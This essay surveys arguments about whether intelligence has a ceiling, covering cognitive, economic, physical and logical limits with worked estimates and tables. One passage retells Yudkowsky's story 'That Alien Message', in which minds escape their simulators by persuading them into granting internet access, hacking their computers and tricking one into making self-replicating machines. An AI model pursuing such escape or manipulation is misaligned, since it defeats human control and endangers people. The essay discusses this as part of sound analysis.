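Kelly argued in a 2017 essay that minds differ along many dimensions. He thinks people who predict superintelligence wrongly imagine a single ladder, with insects near the bottom, humans further up and machines above them. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and that future AIs will be different from us, like visitors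 from another planet, rather than simply above us.

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence isn't a single number, but they reply in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that animal intelligence isn't one either, and humans still far outdo chimpanzees. To make this more precise, suppose each mind has a list of scores, one for each kind of thinking. If mind A scores higher than mind B on every item, A comes out ahead however you weight the items, and "smarter" has a clear meaning for that pair. If each is better at something, which one is smarter depends on the weights. Kelly shows that many pairs of minds are of this second kind, but it doesn't follow that all of them are.

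A mind doesn't need to be ahead on every item to have the advantage. Squirrels are better than us at remembering where they left acorns, but that gives them no power over people. An AI that was much better than us at science, engineering, planning and persuasion would be superior in every way that mattered to a contest, even if it remained worse at folding towels. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* shares Kelly's view that intelligence can't be ranked on one scale. It argues that we should expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious to us, so a silly mistake alone doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

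Kelly's second argument is that engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss Army knife does many things, none of them as well as a specialised tool, and he expects a general mind to have the same weakness. This is a good argument when computing power is fixed. With more of it, though, a system can improve at several things at once, and it can also contain specialists or call on them. Kelly points out that no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class can. That distinction matters little to someone competing with the whole class.

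He comes closest to defending a low ceiling when he asks what evidence we have that humans are not the limit of intelligence, and "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He argues that speed, temperature and everything else physical seem to be finite, so reason is probably finite too. Yudkowsky aptly replies to this sort of argument that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit won't protect you from one. Intelligence could likewise have a finite limit that is far above humans.

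The question is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Kelly's essay. If intelligence has hundreds of dimensions, humans could be near the limit only if they were at or near the maximum on all the important ones, and Kelly says machines have already passed us on some dimensions, such as arithmetic and memory. He also describes the human mind as one odd type in a corner of an enormous space of possible minds, so it would be surprising if it were the best in every important way. He ends by admitting that he could be wrong.

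### Running out of things to know

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Limits of Intelligence*, offers two arguments. The first, which he developed from the work of Thomas Nagel, is that some facts are accessible only to minds of the right kind. A scientist could learn everything about a bat's brain and still not know what it is like to navigate by echoes. Thinking harder wouldn't help, because the scientist would need to have the experience, or one very like it.

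If McGinn is right, this limit applies to every mind without echolocation, however intelligent. But it limits a particular kind of knowledge and would do little to limit ability. An AI that didn't know what it is like to be a bat could still predict where the bat will fly, cure its diseases or build a better sonar. The same goes for an AI that didn't know what it is like to be a person. McGinn notes that someone could get around the limit by acquiring the experience, and he doesn't think the argument settles whether intelligence in general has a ceiling.

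His second, more ambitious argument is that intelligence consists in grasping reality, reality is finite, and so intelligence must stop increasing when there is nothing left to grasp. He compares reality to checkers, where he thinks nobody will ever be massively better than you or me because, once you know the rules, "there is nowhere else to go". He doubts that even a vastly superior species would be much better than us at logic, arithmetic, chess or interpreting Shakespeare. He speculates that we are about nine tenths of the way to the limit.

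Of all these writers, McGinn most clearly places the limit just above human intelligence. But he confuses knowing the rules of a game with being good at it. Even at checkers, a champion will beat a casual player almost every time, although both know the rules perfectly. Chess programs play by the same rules as grandmasters and beat them easily. Anyone can learn in a minute that "if A then B" together with A implies B, but finding a proof that takes 10,000 such steps is much harder.

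The estimate of nine tenths isn't based on a calculation, and recent events count against it. In 2026 OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to answer since the 1930s. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026), a sceptical column, gives this example but makes a more modest claim, that the more you know, the harder it becomes to learn more. This could slow progress a great deal even if any limit is far above human intelligence.

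### Where the curve might flatten

Of these arguments, only Chollet's recent one and McGinn's second would put a ceiling near human level if they succeeded. Chollet's concerns efficiency at learning, and McGinn's rests on a guess. Kelly raises the possibility without arguing for it. Christiano's point and McGinn's first argument establish limits of some kind, while Deutsch's argument and Chollet's from 2017 address other questions.

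The neurosurgeon Jeffrey Arle named the general idea in a 2025 paper, *The Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis*, which he announced in a comment on the novelist Hugh Howey's essay *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*. An asymptote is a level that a curve approaches without reaching, and it can be at any height. Showing that intelligence levels off near human level therefore requires a further argument, or evidence that machines built in quite different ways, and given more and more computing power, keep stopping a little above human level at many kinds of task.

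Howey looks for such evidence in chess. He notes that the best programs passed us but then slowed down at a rating somewhere above 3,500, while the best humans seem to stop at around 3,000. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 500 higher can expect to win about 95% of the points in a match. Howey concludes that computers will probably hit a limit as we have, but "at some multiple beyond us".

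## The case that the world limits what more intelligence can achieve

A cancer researcher needs patients, equipment, money and permission as well as good ideas. Even if machines come to think far better than people, their results may improve much less because one of these other things runs short. Someone can hold this view without believing that intelligence itself has a low limit.

### Intelligence and power

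*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known version of this case. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its largest effects to take decades, and think people can stay in control of it throughout. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", partly because people who use the word tend to treat intelligence and power as the same thing.

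People have much the same brains as their ancestors did 10,000 years ago, but better tools have given them far more power, meaning roughly the ability to change their surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be another such tool. This history shows that power can grow while intelligence stays the same, but not that more intelligence would add little. People needed intelligence to invent the tools, and chimpanzees have invented very few.

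Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, draws a similar distinction. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, then realised that this seemed to make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. The problem mostly disappears if we take "a wide range" seriously, because Stalin's success depended on a particular party at a particular moment, and he might have achieved very little as a chemist or a shopkeeper.

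Patel makes a stronger argument when he says that power comes mainly from authority and from the trust that gets many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. So Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world. One reader replied that an AI might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill, and that thousands of copies could pursue the same goals. The British example supports this reply as much as it supports Patel's argument, because if intelligence brings power mainly to groups, a large group of cooperating copies seems well placed to gain it.

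### Tasks with little room for improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people are already close to the best possible performance at some important tasks. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of their essay, gives geopolitical forecasting and persuasion as examples. Their reason is "irreducible error", the part of a prediction's error that remains however good the predictor is. Suppose the best human forecasters have an average error of 20 points. If 19 of those points come from chance, a perfect forecaster could cut the error by only 5%, but if 5 of them do, it could cut the error by 75%.

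Nobody can infer the size of the irreducible part directly from human scores, because a pattern that no one has noticed looks like chance. The size also depends on what the forecaster can measure. Even a coin toss is predictable to someone who knows exactly how fast the coin is rising and spinning. Critics therefore dispute the predictions about forecasting and persuasion. *ai is not normal technology* rejects both, and Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, leans about 70–30 towards the view that there is room to improve on today's best forecasters.

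### Slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to come from people and organisations. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and businesses. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better method has little effect on the economy until it has passed through all three.

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously overtake them. Nine years later, according to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic in the United States was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. The figures don't measure how well the models read scans, but they suggest that a hospital can use AI extensively and still want more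 of the specialists AI was supposed to replace.

Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In a November 2026 restatement with Rishi Bommasani, they now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, though they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects, and they place themselves high on both.

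Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly. Others answer that clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and the need to keep patients safe. Kapoor and colleagues agree that this is the bottleneck, but they think the discussion should also cover whether testing could become faster, for example by trying drugs in computer simulations or by reforming the regulators. A rule that people can change is a much weaker limit than a law of physics, although changing it may take longer than developing the AI.

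Kapoor and colleagues say that many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to easily overcome such obstacles, and they link to an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. This is a little unfair to Amodei, whose essay discusses the obstacles at length.

### How much being smarter helps

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. He asks what would limit it. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, chose this line from Amodei's writing: "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust."

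Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output you get from a little more of it while the other inputs stay the same. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reprints his example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has 100 planes and 100 pilots who each fly alone, a hundred more pilots won't put another plane in the air. Amodei suggests treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with each task and how soon.

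He names five factors that could limit progress when intelligence is plentiful. The online simulator *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* summarises them as experiment time, data, intrinsic complexity, human constraints and physical law. Genewein and colleagues include several of these in their list of limits on superintelligence.

Experiments often take as long as the thing they measure. If doctors want to know whether a treatment keeps people alive for five years, they have to wait five years. Genewein and colleagues call this the limit of real time, and apply it to anything that nobody can simulate accurately enough, such as living organisms, economies and the weather. Building things also takes time and energy. Genewein and colleagues add that some arrangements of matter are logically possible but physically unreachable.

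No amount of thought can answer some questions, because the data is missing. If a letter burned unread and no other trace of its contents survives, a superintelligent historian can only guess what it said. Limited measurement precision also restricts forecasts of chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Each further ten days requires another thousandfold improvement in precision.

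Human constraints include laws, customs and people's refusal to cooperate. Physics sets the firmest limits, such as the speed of light, but few everyday projects come near them.

### A drug that takes ten years

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop. Three years are spent on thinking, such as choosing a target in the body, designing molecules and interpreting results. The other seven are spent waiting for cells, animals, patients and regulators. These numbers are illustrative. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 7.3 years. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project still takes seven years, which is about 1.4 times as fast as before.

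In general, if thinking takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (f/s + (1 − f))

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. As s grows, the result approaches 1/(1 − f) but never exceeds it. With f at 0.3, a mind a million times faster than ours would be barely more useful than one ten times faster.

But the formula assumes that faster thinking leaves the experiments unchanged. Some of the seven years may be spent testing molecules that a better chemist would have rejected, or repeating a trial that a better statistician would have designed properly the first time. If a fraction r of the waiting remains, the speed-up becomes 1 / (f/s + r(1 − f)), which gives very different results.

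| Speed of thinking | Waiting that remains | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | All | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 times faster | All | 7.3 years | 1.4 |
| Instant | All | 7 years | 1.4 |
| As now | Half | 6.5 years | 1.5 |
| Instant | Half | 3.5 years | 2.9 |
| Instant | A tenth | 0.7 years | 14 |

In fields where experiments take most of the time, halving the wait for results can speed up research more than making thinking instant. Better judgement may therefore matter more than faster thinking, at least in those fields.

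Better judgement could also increase output without shortening any project. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials works, and AI raises this to one in two. Each trial takes as long as before, but the same number of trials produces five times as many useful drugs.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, argues that sceptics who point to bottlenecks rarely give a convincing figure for how much acceleration those bottlenecks would still allow. The figure matters because slow trials, for example, are compatible with a speed-up of 1.4 times or of 14 times, which would have very different effects on the world. The review still calls explosive growth far from certain.

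### Finding a way round

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how far a better mind could reduce r. On an imaginary Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars start to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit of information a second. They stop after a month and a half, when they have sent about 4.2 million bits. Scientists study the pattern for the next ten years, and one of their two leading theories is that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture then arrives and fits that theory. After the third, they understand much of the physics of another universe, and later pictures hold few surprises.

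Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might not be the hypothesis it favoured most. In theory, one bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so n bits can at best pick out one of 2^n equally likely possibilities. Twenty bits would be enough to pick out one in a million, and an ordinary webcam frame holds millions of bits.

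However, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, those bits carry information only about things they are correlated with. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are only about one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to detect. A superintelligence might think of Einstein's theory from the video, but it would need other observations, such as the orbit of Mercury, to confirm it. Similarly, video of apples can't show whether a new drug damages the liver. A better mind needs less evidence, but that evidence must still be relevant, and getting it may require a slow experiment.

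*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that learning itself probably has mathematical speed limits, because a system has to build its inferences one after another. That seems right, but a fast machine could still get through a long chain of inferences quickly if each step needs only computing.

The second half of the story is about avoiding slow steps altogether. The pictures come from aliens who run the humans' universe as a simulation, and who think so slowly that one of their days lasts more than a hundred million human years. It takes the humans three alien days to get around this slowness. They talk the aliens into providing internet access, break into their computers, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive by post. The contents assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build better ones, and from then on the humans can act at their own speed.

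It is a story, and its plan works on the first attempt, which laboratory work seldom does. The plan also requires simulations of an unfamiliar chemistry accurate enough to replace most testing. There is some real evidence that prediction can replace experiments. AlphaFold, for example, can save biologists months of laboratory work on a protein's shape. But it had to learn from shapes biologists had already measured, and knowing a protein's shape doesn't establish that a drug is safe.

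The humans in the story also don't ask anyone's permission. Clinical trials slow down a company that obeys the law, but they wouldn't slow down an AI that wasn't trying to sell medicine or avoid harming people. Such limits therefore delay the benefits of AI more reliably than the dangers.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Amodei expects the other factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but he expects it to find more and more ways around them later, except where physical law forbids it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that bottlenecks exist, but they point out in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* that people reached the Moon despite the many limitations of human intelligence. The two sides still disagree about how many slow steps better thinking can remove, and how soon.

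Drug trials could supply part of the answer. If the drugs that AI selects succeed in trials much more often than those that people select, better thinking is preventing failed experiments, and the lower rows of the table become realistic. If they reach trials sooner but fail just as often, 1.4 is nearer the truth. If regulators began to accept simulations in place of some tests on animals or people, that would show that institutions can speed up as well. In forecasting, it would suggest a limit if quite different methods, given more data and computing power, all stopped improving at about the same level of error.

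How much the world limits intelligence will probably differ from field to field. Mathematicians, unlike medical researchers, don't have to wait for patients to recover. If thinking takes 99% of the time needed to prove a theorem, making the thinking instant would speed up the work a hundredfold, even if everything else took as long as it does now.

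## What physics allows a thinking machine

Unlike the rules for drug trials, the laws of physics can't be changed. Genewein and colleagues list four physical bounds on any computer, whatever program it runs: the energy it takes to erase information, the number of operations per second, the amount of information that fits in a given space, and the speed of signals. Brains are subject to the same bounds, so how far AI could exceed them depends partly on how far brains are from each bound.

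### The energy to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. Suppose a computer resets a bit, a single 0 or 1, to 0 and keeps no record of its old value. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd explains why this can't be free. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the old value has to leave a trace somewhere. If the trace isn't in another part of the computer's memory, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least heat per erased bit is

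E = k_B T ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple one metre, and it is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

Physicists have tested Landauer's principle in the laboratory. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) cites a 2012 experiment and a more precise one from 2014. In the 2012 experiment, a microscopic bead could sit in either of two positions, which made it a one-bit memory. The more slowly the researchers erased the bit, the closer the heat released came to Landauer's minimum.

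Ordinary chips use far more energy than this. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much more efficient chips could get with CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all of them. Ordinary heat could flip a bit that a transistor stored with only Landauer's energy, so the paper allows 10 to 100 times as much. Each arithmetic operation also switches at least 30 transistors, and probably many more, and has to charge the wires between them. Wires now seem to use more energy than transistors do.

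Ho and colleagues conclude that CMOS chips could reach about 5 × 10^15 low-precision operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. They aimed only to get the order of magnitude right. Efficiency has recently doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold improvement would take about 20 years.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, three pairs of inputs could have produced it, and the gate has lost the information about which one did. Landauer thought most real computation would need many steps like this. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) recounts that Charles Bennett challenged this assumption in 1973 by showing how to convert any program into one that never loses information.

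The Toffoli gate is a simple example. It takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two. The first two bits are still there, so the gate has erased nothing.

A long computation of this kind leaves behind many intermediate results, and erasing them would dissipate the energy the method is meant to save. Bennett's solution was to copy the answer and then run the computation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state. The program then takes about twice as long and needs enough memory to hold the intermediate results until it undoes them.

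Engineers are only beginning to build reversible chips. An ordinary chip charges its wires and then loses that energy as heat, while a reversible chip recovers some of it by raising and lowering its voltages gradually. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares the reversible kind to a pendulum and the ordinary kind to a hammer. The experimental chip, Ice River, from the London startup Vaire Computing, cuts power use by around 30%, according to TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. The physics site FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates of up to 4,000-fold savings, and that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

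A partly reversible design may save less energy than expected. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing these circuits, explains that a gate that erases a bit loses about as much energy as it takes to switch a transistor, far more than Landauer's minimum. Gradual voltage changes also make each step slower. And every real computer makes errors, which it can't correct without erasing information. So reversible computing might get far below Landauer's limit, but it will still use some energy.

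### The most a kilogram could do

Quantum mechanics limits speed as well. To flip a bit, a physical system has to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that this takes at least h/4E seconds, where E is the system's average energy and h is Planck's constant. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

4E/h operations per second.

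A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, by E = mc², so it could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Adding processors doesn't raise the total, because each one gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly. Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a bound of mc²/h, a quarter as high. Critics objected to his reasoning, but a fourfold difference is small at this scale.

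Lloyd imagines an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram, fills one litre and runs at this limit. Nobody could use it, because all its matter would have to turn into energy and its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting its errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the Sun's power output.

Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter, with its atoms intact and one bit stored on each nucleus. It could hold about 10^25 bits and perform about 10^40 operations a second. But if each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Unless a computer is almost perfectly reversible, heat will limit its speed long before quantum mechanics does.

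The bound on memory comes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a kilogram in a litre, this is about 10^42 bits. Only black holes reach the bound, and a one-kilogram black hole would be so tiny that it could hold just 4 × 10^16 bits. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram spread through a whole litre could hold about 2 × 10^31.

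By comparison, Jacob Cannell's forum post *Brain Efficiency* uses a figure of about 10^15 bits for a brain-sized network. Storing one bit per atom would give ten billion times as much. Retrieving the information would be harder than storing it. A computer reading 10^12 bits a second would take thousands of years to read a memory of 10^23 bits.

### Why bigger machines are slower to coordinate

Light takes 3.3 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, so it completes about six million cycles in that time. Light travels only 16 centimetres in a single cycle. If every step of a calculation depends on a result from the far end of a large machine, the machine will spend nearly all its time waiting.

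This limits some work much more than other work. Distant computers can each search a different library without communicating, but they can't divide up a long proof in which each line depends on the one before. In *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*, Jason Resch (2023) says that a larger volume allows more memory but slows any processing that can't run in parallel.

A large machine need not be slow by human standards, though. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so they cross ten centimetres of brain in a millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could in principle send signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does, although real cables and switches would add delays. A machine that did this a million times faster would have to fit within about 30 centimetres.

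### The brain compared with chips

The brain runs on about 20 watts. In a talk covered by Digital Watch's *Keynote-Surya Ganguli*, the physicist Surya Ganguli contrasted this with the megawatts that AI uses. He said the difference arises because digital computers switch quickly and reliably, while biology uses slow, unreliable steps.

The amount of computing the brain does for its 20 watts is much harder to estimate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he gives most weight estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Its results mostly fall between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second.

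Another method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for each FLOP needed to imitate it, imitating it should take no more than that many FLOP per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He also warns that these are back-of-the-envelope figures and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

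An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a single chip matches Carlsmith's middle estimate. Cannell calculates that one 2021 graphics chip had enough processing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding the network would take about 1,000 chips, which could then run 1,000 copies of it at once.

The table compares energy efficiency, with Carlsmith's estimates divided by 20 watts. The figures for today's chips and for Landauer's limit come from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). They are only roughly comparable, because they are based on different levels of numerical precision.

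| System | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, if 10^13 FLOP per second can match it | 5 × 10^11 |
| Today's chips | 10^13 |
| Brain, if it takes 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Brain, if it takes 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Best possible CMOS chips | 5 × 10^15 |
| Landauer's limit, at ten erased bits per FLOP | 3 × 10^19 |

On the middle estimate, the brain is about five times as efficient as today's chips, and Landauer's limit is 600,000 times higher still.

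Cannell disputes that last gap, arguing that the brain is already within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for its size. This is partly because reliable signals need more than Landauer's minimum, and partly because moving bits along wires also takes energy. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long and assumes that a bit needs at least a minimum amount of energy to cross each tile. By this reasoning, sending a bit one millimetre takes at least 10 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), and the brain's wiring is close to that minimum.

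The point about reliability is sound for ordinary circuits, but the one about wires probably isn't. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* collects the best replies to a public challenge. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the voltage in a short wire on a chip rises almost simultaneously along its whole length, so nothing copies the bit from tile to tile. Another critic calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's supposed minimum. Such a cable couldn't fit on a chip, but its lower losses show that the minimum isn't a law of physics. The contest's organiser, who had been sympathetic to Cannell, became much more sceptical.

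Even if Cannell were right, machines could use far more energy than brains do. A rack in a data centre draws about 10 kilowatts, enough to power 500 brains.

### How much headroom is left

In a note for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill estimate how far effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits. They leave out regulation and other human constraints, and accept that progress could slow long before reaching those limits. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

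They start the calculation for chips from Landauer's limit of 3 × 10^20 erased bits per joule. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases eight bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more, so they assume ten per FLOP. This gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, three million times today's 10^13. The difference is about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which they count as 6 in their totals.

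Today's kind of chip could gain only about two of those six orders of magnitude, based on the 200-fold estimate from Ho and colleagues. The rest would need a technology that nobody has developed. If its switches needed 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to be reliable, one or two orders of magnitude would be lost. Reversible computing might restore them or add more.

The second part is the number of chips, which Davidson and his colleagues limit by the energy available to run them. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity when they wrote their note, and they suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold. They also suppose that solar power on Earth could increase the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, the two increases give a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. The world now uses around 20 terawatts, so the increase in energy supply would mean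 capturing about a third of all the sunlight reaching Earth. This is physically possible, but people might object to it. Capturing the Sun's entire output would add another factor of a billion, or 9 orders of magnitude.

The software estimate starts from how much computation a person uses to learn. Davidson and his colleagues put this at 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime, which is about 30 years at Carlsmith's rate of 10^15 per second. Before OpenAI had released GPT-6, they guessed that its training would take 10^29 FLOP. If each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's, software would have to become 100,000 times (5 orders of magnitude) more efficient to match human learning. They then add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain. For example, people spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of the material they learn from could be better. The total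 is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The note adds these figures up, since adding orders of magnitude means multiplying the factors they stand for.

| Sources of growth | Total orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | 12 |
| Software and chip technology (adds 6) | 18 |
| The same, with more chips powered on Earth (adds 5) | 23 |
| The same, with all the Sun's output (adds 9) | 32 |

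Software is the largest entry before the Sun is included, and by far the least well supported. The other estimates start from measured quantities, such as the energy in sunlight, but no law of physics gives a limit for software. The first 5 orders of magnitude depend on Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain. They would fall to 3 if the right figure were 10^17, and rise to 7 if it were 10^13. The other 4 to 10 depend largely on informed guesses about how much better than the brain a learner could be. Allowing for both uncertainties, the total is 7 to 17 orders of magnitude.

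The last 9 orders of magnitude have a different weakness, which is slow communication. A message would take about 17 minutes to cross a ring of solar-powered computers as wide as the Earth's orbit. The ring could run a vast number of separate minds, but a single mind spread across it would be very slow.

Far more conservative assumptions still leave a lot of headroom. If software never improved again, chips got only the 200-fold gain that Ho and colleagues think CMOS allows, and AI's share of a fixed electricity supply rose a hundredfold, the world could do 20,000 times as much AI computation as it did when Forethought published the note. But exponential growth uses up headroom quickly. At the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, even 23 orders of magnitude would last only 23 years.

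### Operations are not abilities

Resch argues that bounds on computation imply a bound on intelligence, since intelligence depends on computation and memory. That seems right, but the bound is extremely high. A kilogram of ordinary matter performing Lloyd's 10^40 operations a second would be 25 orders of magnitude faster than Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP per second. Each FLOP takes many elementary operations, but even at 100,000 per FLOP, the gap would still be 20 orders of magnitude.

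However, a gap in operations per second doesn't imply a gap in ability. One reader of the Cannell contest noted that a person might need several minutes to multiply two decimal numbers, which is less than 0.008 FLOP per second. A pocket calculator is far faster, but the same person can run a business or comfort a child, and imitating the brain that does this may take 10^15 FLOP per second. What a machine can do with its operations depends on its algorithms and the difficulty of the problem, and the laws of physics alone don't determine either.

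## What logic and computational complexity rule out

Algorithms have limits that better hardware can't remove. Mathematicians have proved that some questions have no general solution method, and that some calculations need a minimum number of steps. They also suspect many limits that nobody has proved. In late 2026, AI systems refuted one of the best-known suspected limits and proved several others.

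### Questions that no program can settle

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could. You could then write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code, then runs for ever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run for ever. H is wrong about D in both cases, so it can't be right about every program.

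The theorem rules out only a method that works in every case. A program could still be right in most of the cases engineers care about, and software companies use such programs to look for bugs.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is closely related to the halting problem. It states that for any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and that a computer could list, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof from those axioms. If the axioms could correctly settle whether every program stops, a computer could solve the halting problem by going through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it reached one that settled the question for a given program. But no computer can solve the halting problem.

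Some of the unprovable statements are about specific numbers. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a certain kind of simple computer, with n internal states, can take before it stops. BB(5) is 47,176,870. In 2016 Scott Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the standard axioms of set theory, on which nearly all of mathematics rests, can't determine the value of BB(8000). Aaronson (2026) reports that a rapid series of AI-assisted improvements has extended this result down to BB(230). A superintelligence that used only those axioms could never prove the value of BB(230). It could add new axioms, but so could we, and neither of us would have a general way to check that the new axioms didn't lead to contradictions.

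These theorems seem to limit people as much as they limit machines. For example, a program that searches for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is greater than 2, will stop only if Fermat's last theorem is false. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that it never stops.

The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, arguing that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a given formal system can't prove and, as Genewein and colleagues note, that consciousness may depend on new physics that no computer could simulate. But Gödel's unprovable statement is only guaranteed to be true if the system is consistent, and people have no reliable way to establish that for a system as complicated as a human mind. Nobody has yet found a kind of problem that people can always solve but no program could.

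### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved the no-free-lunch theorems. They show that every method of learning or search does equally well on average over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally.

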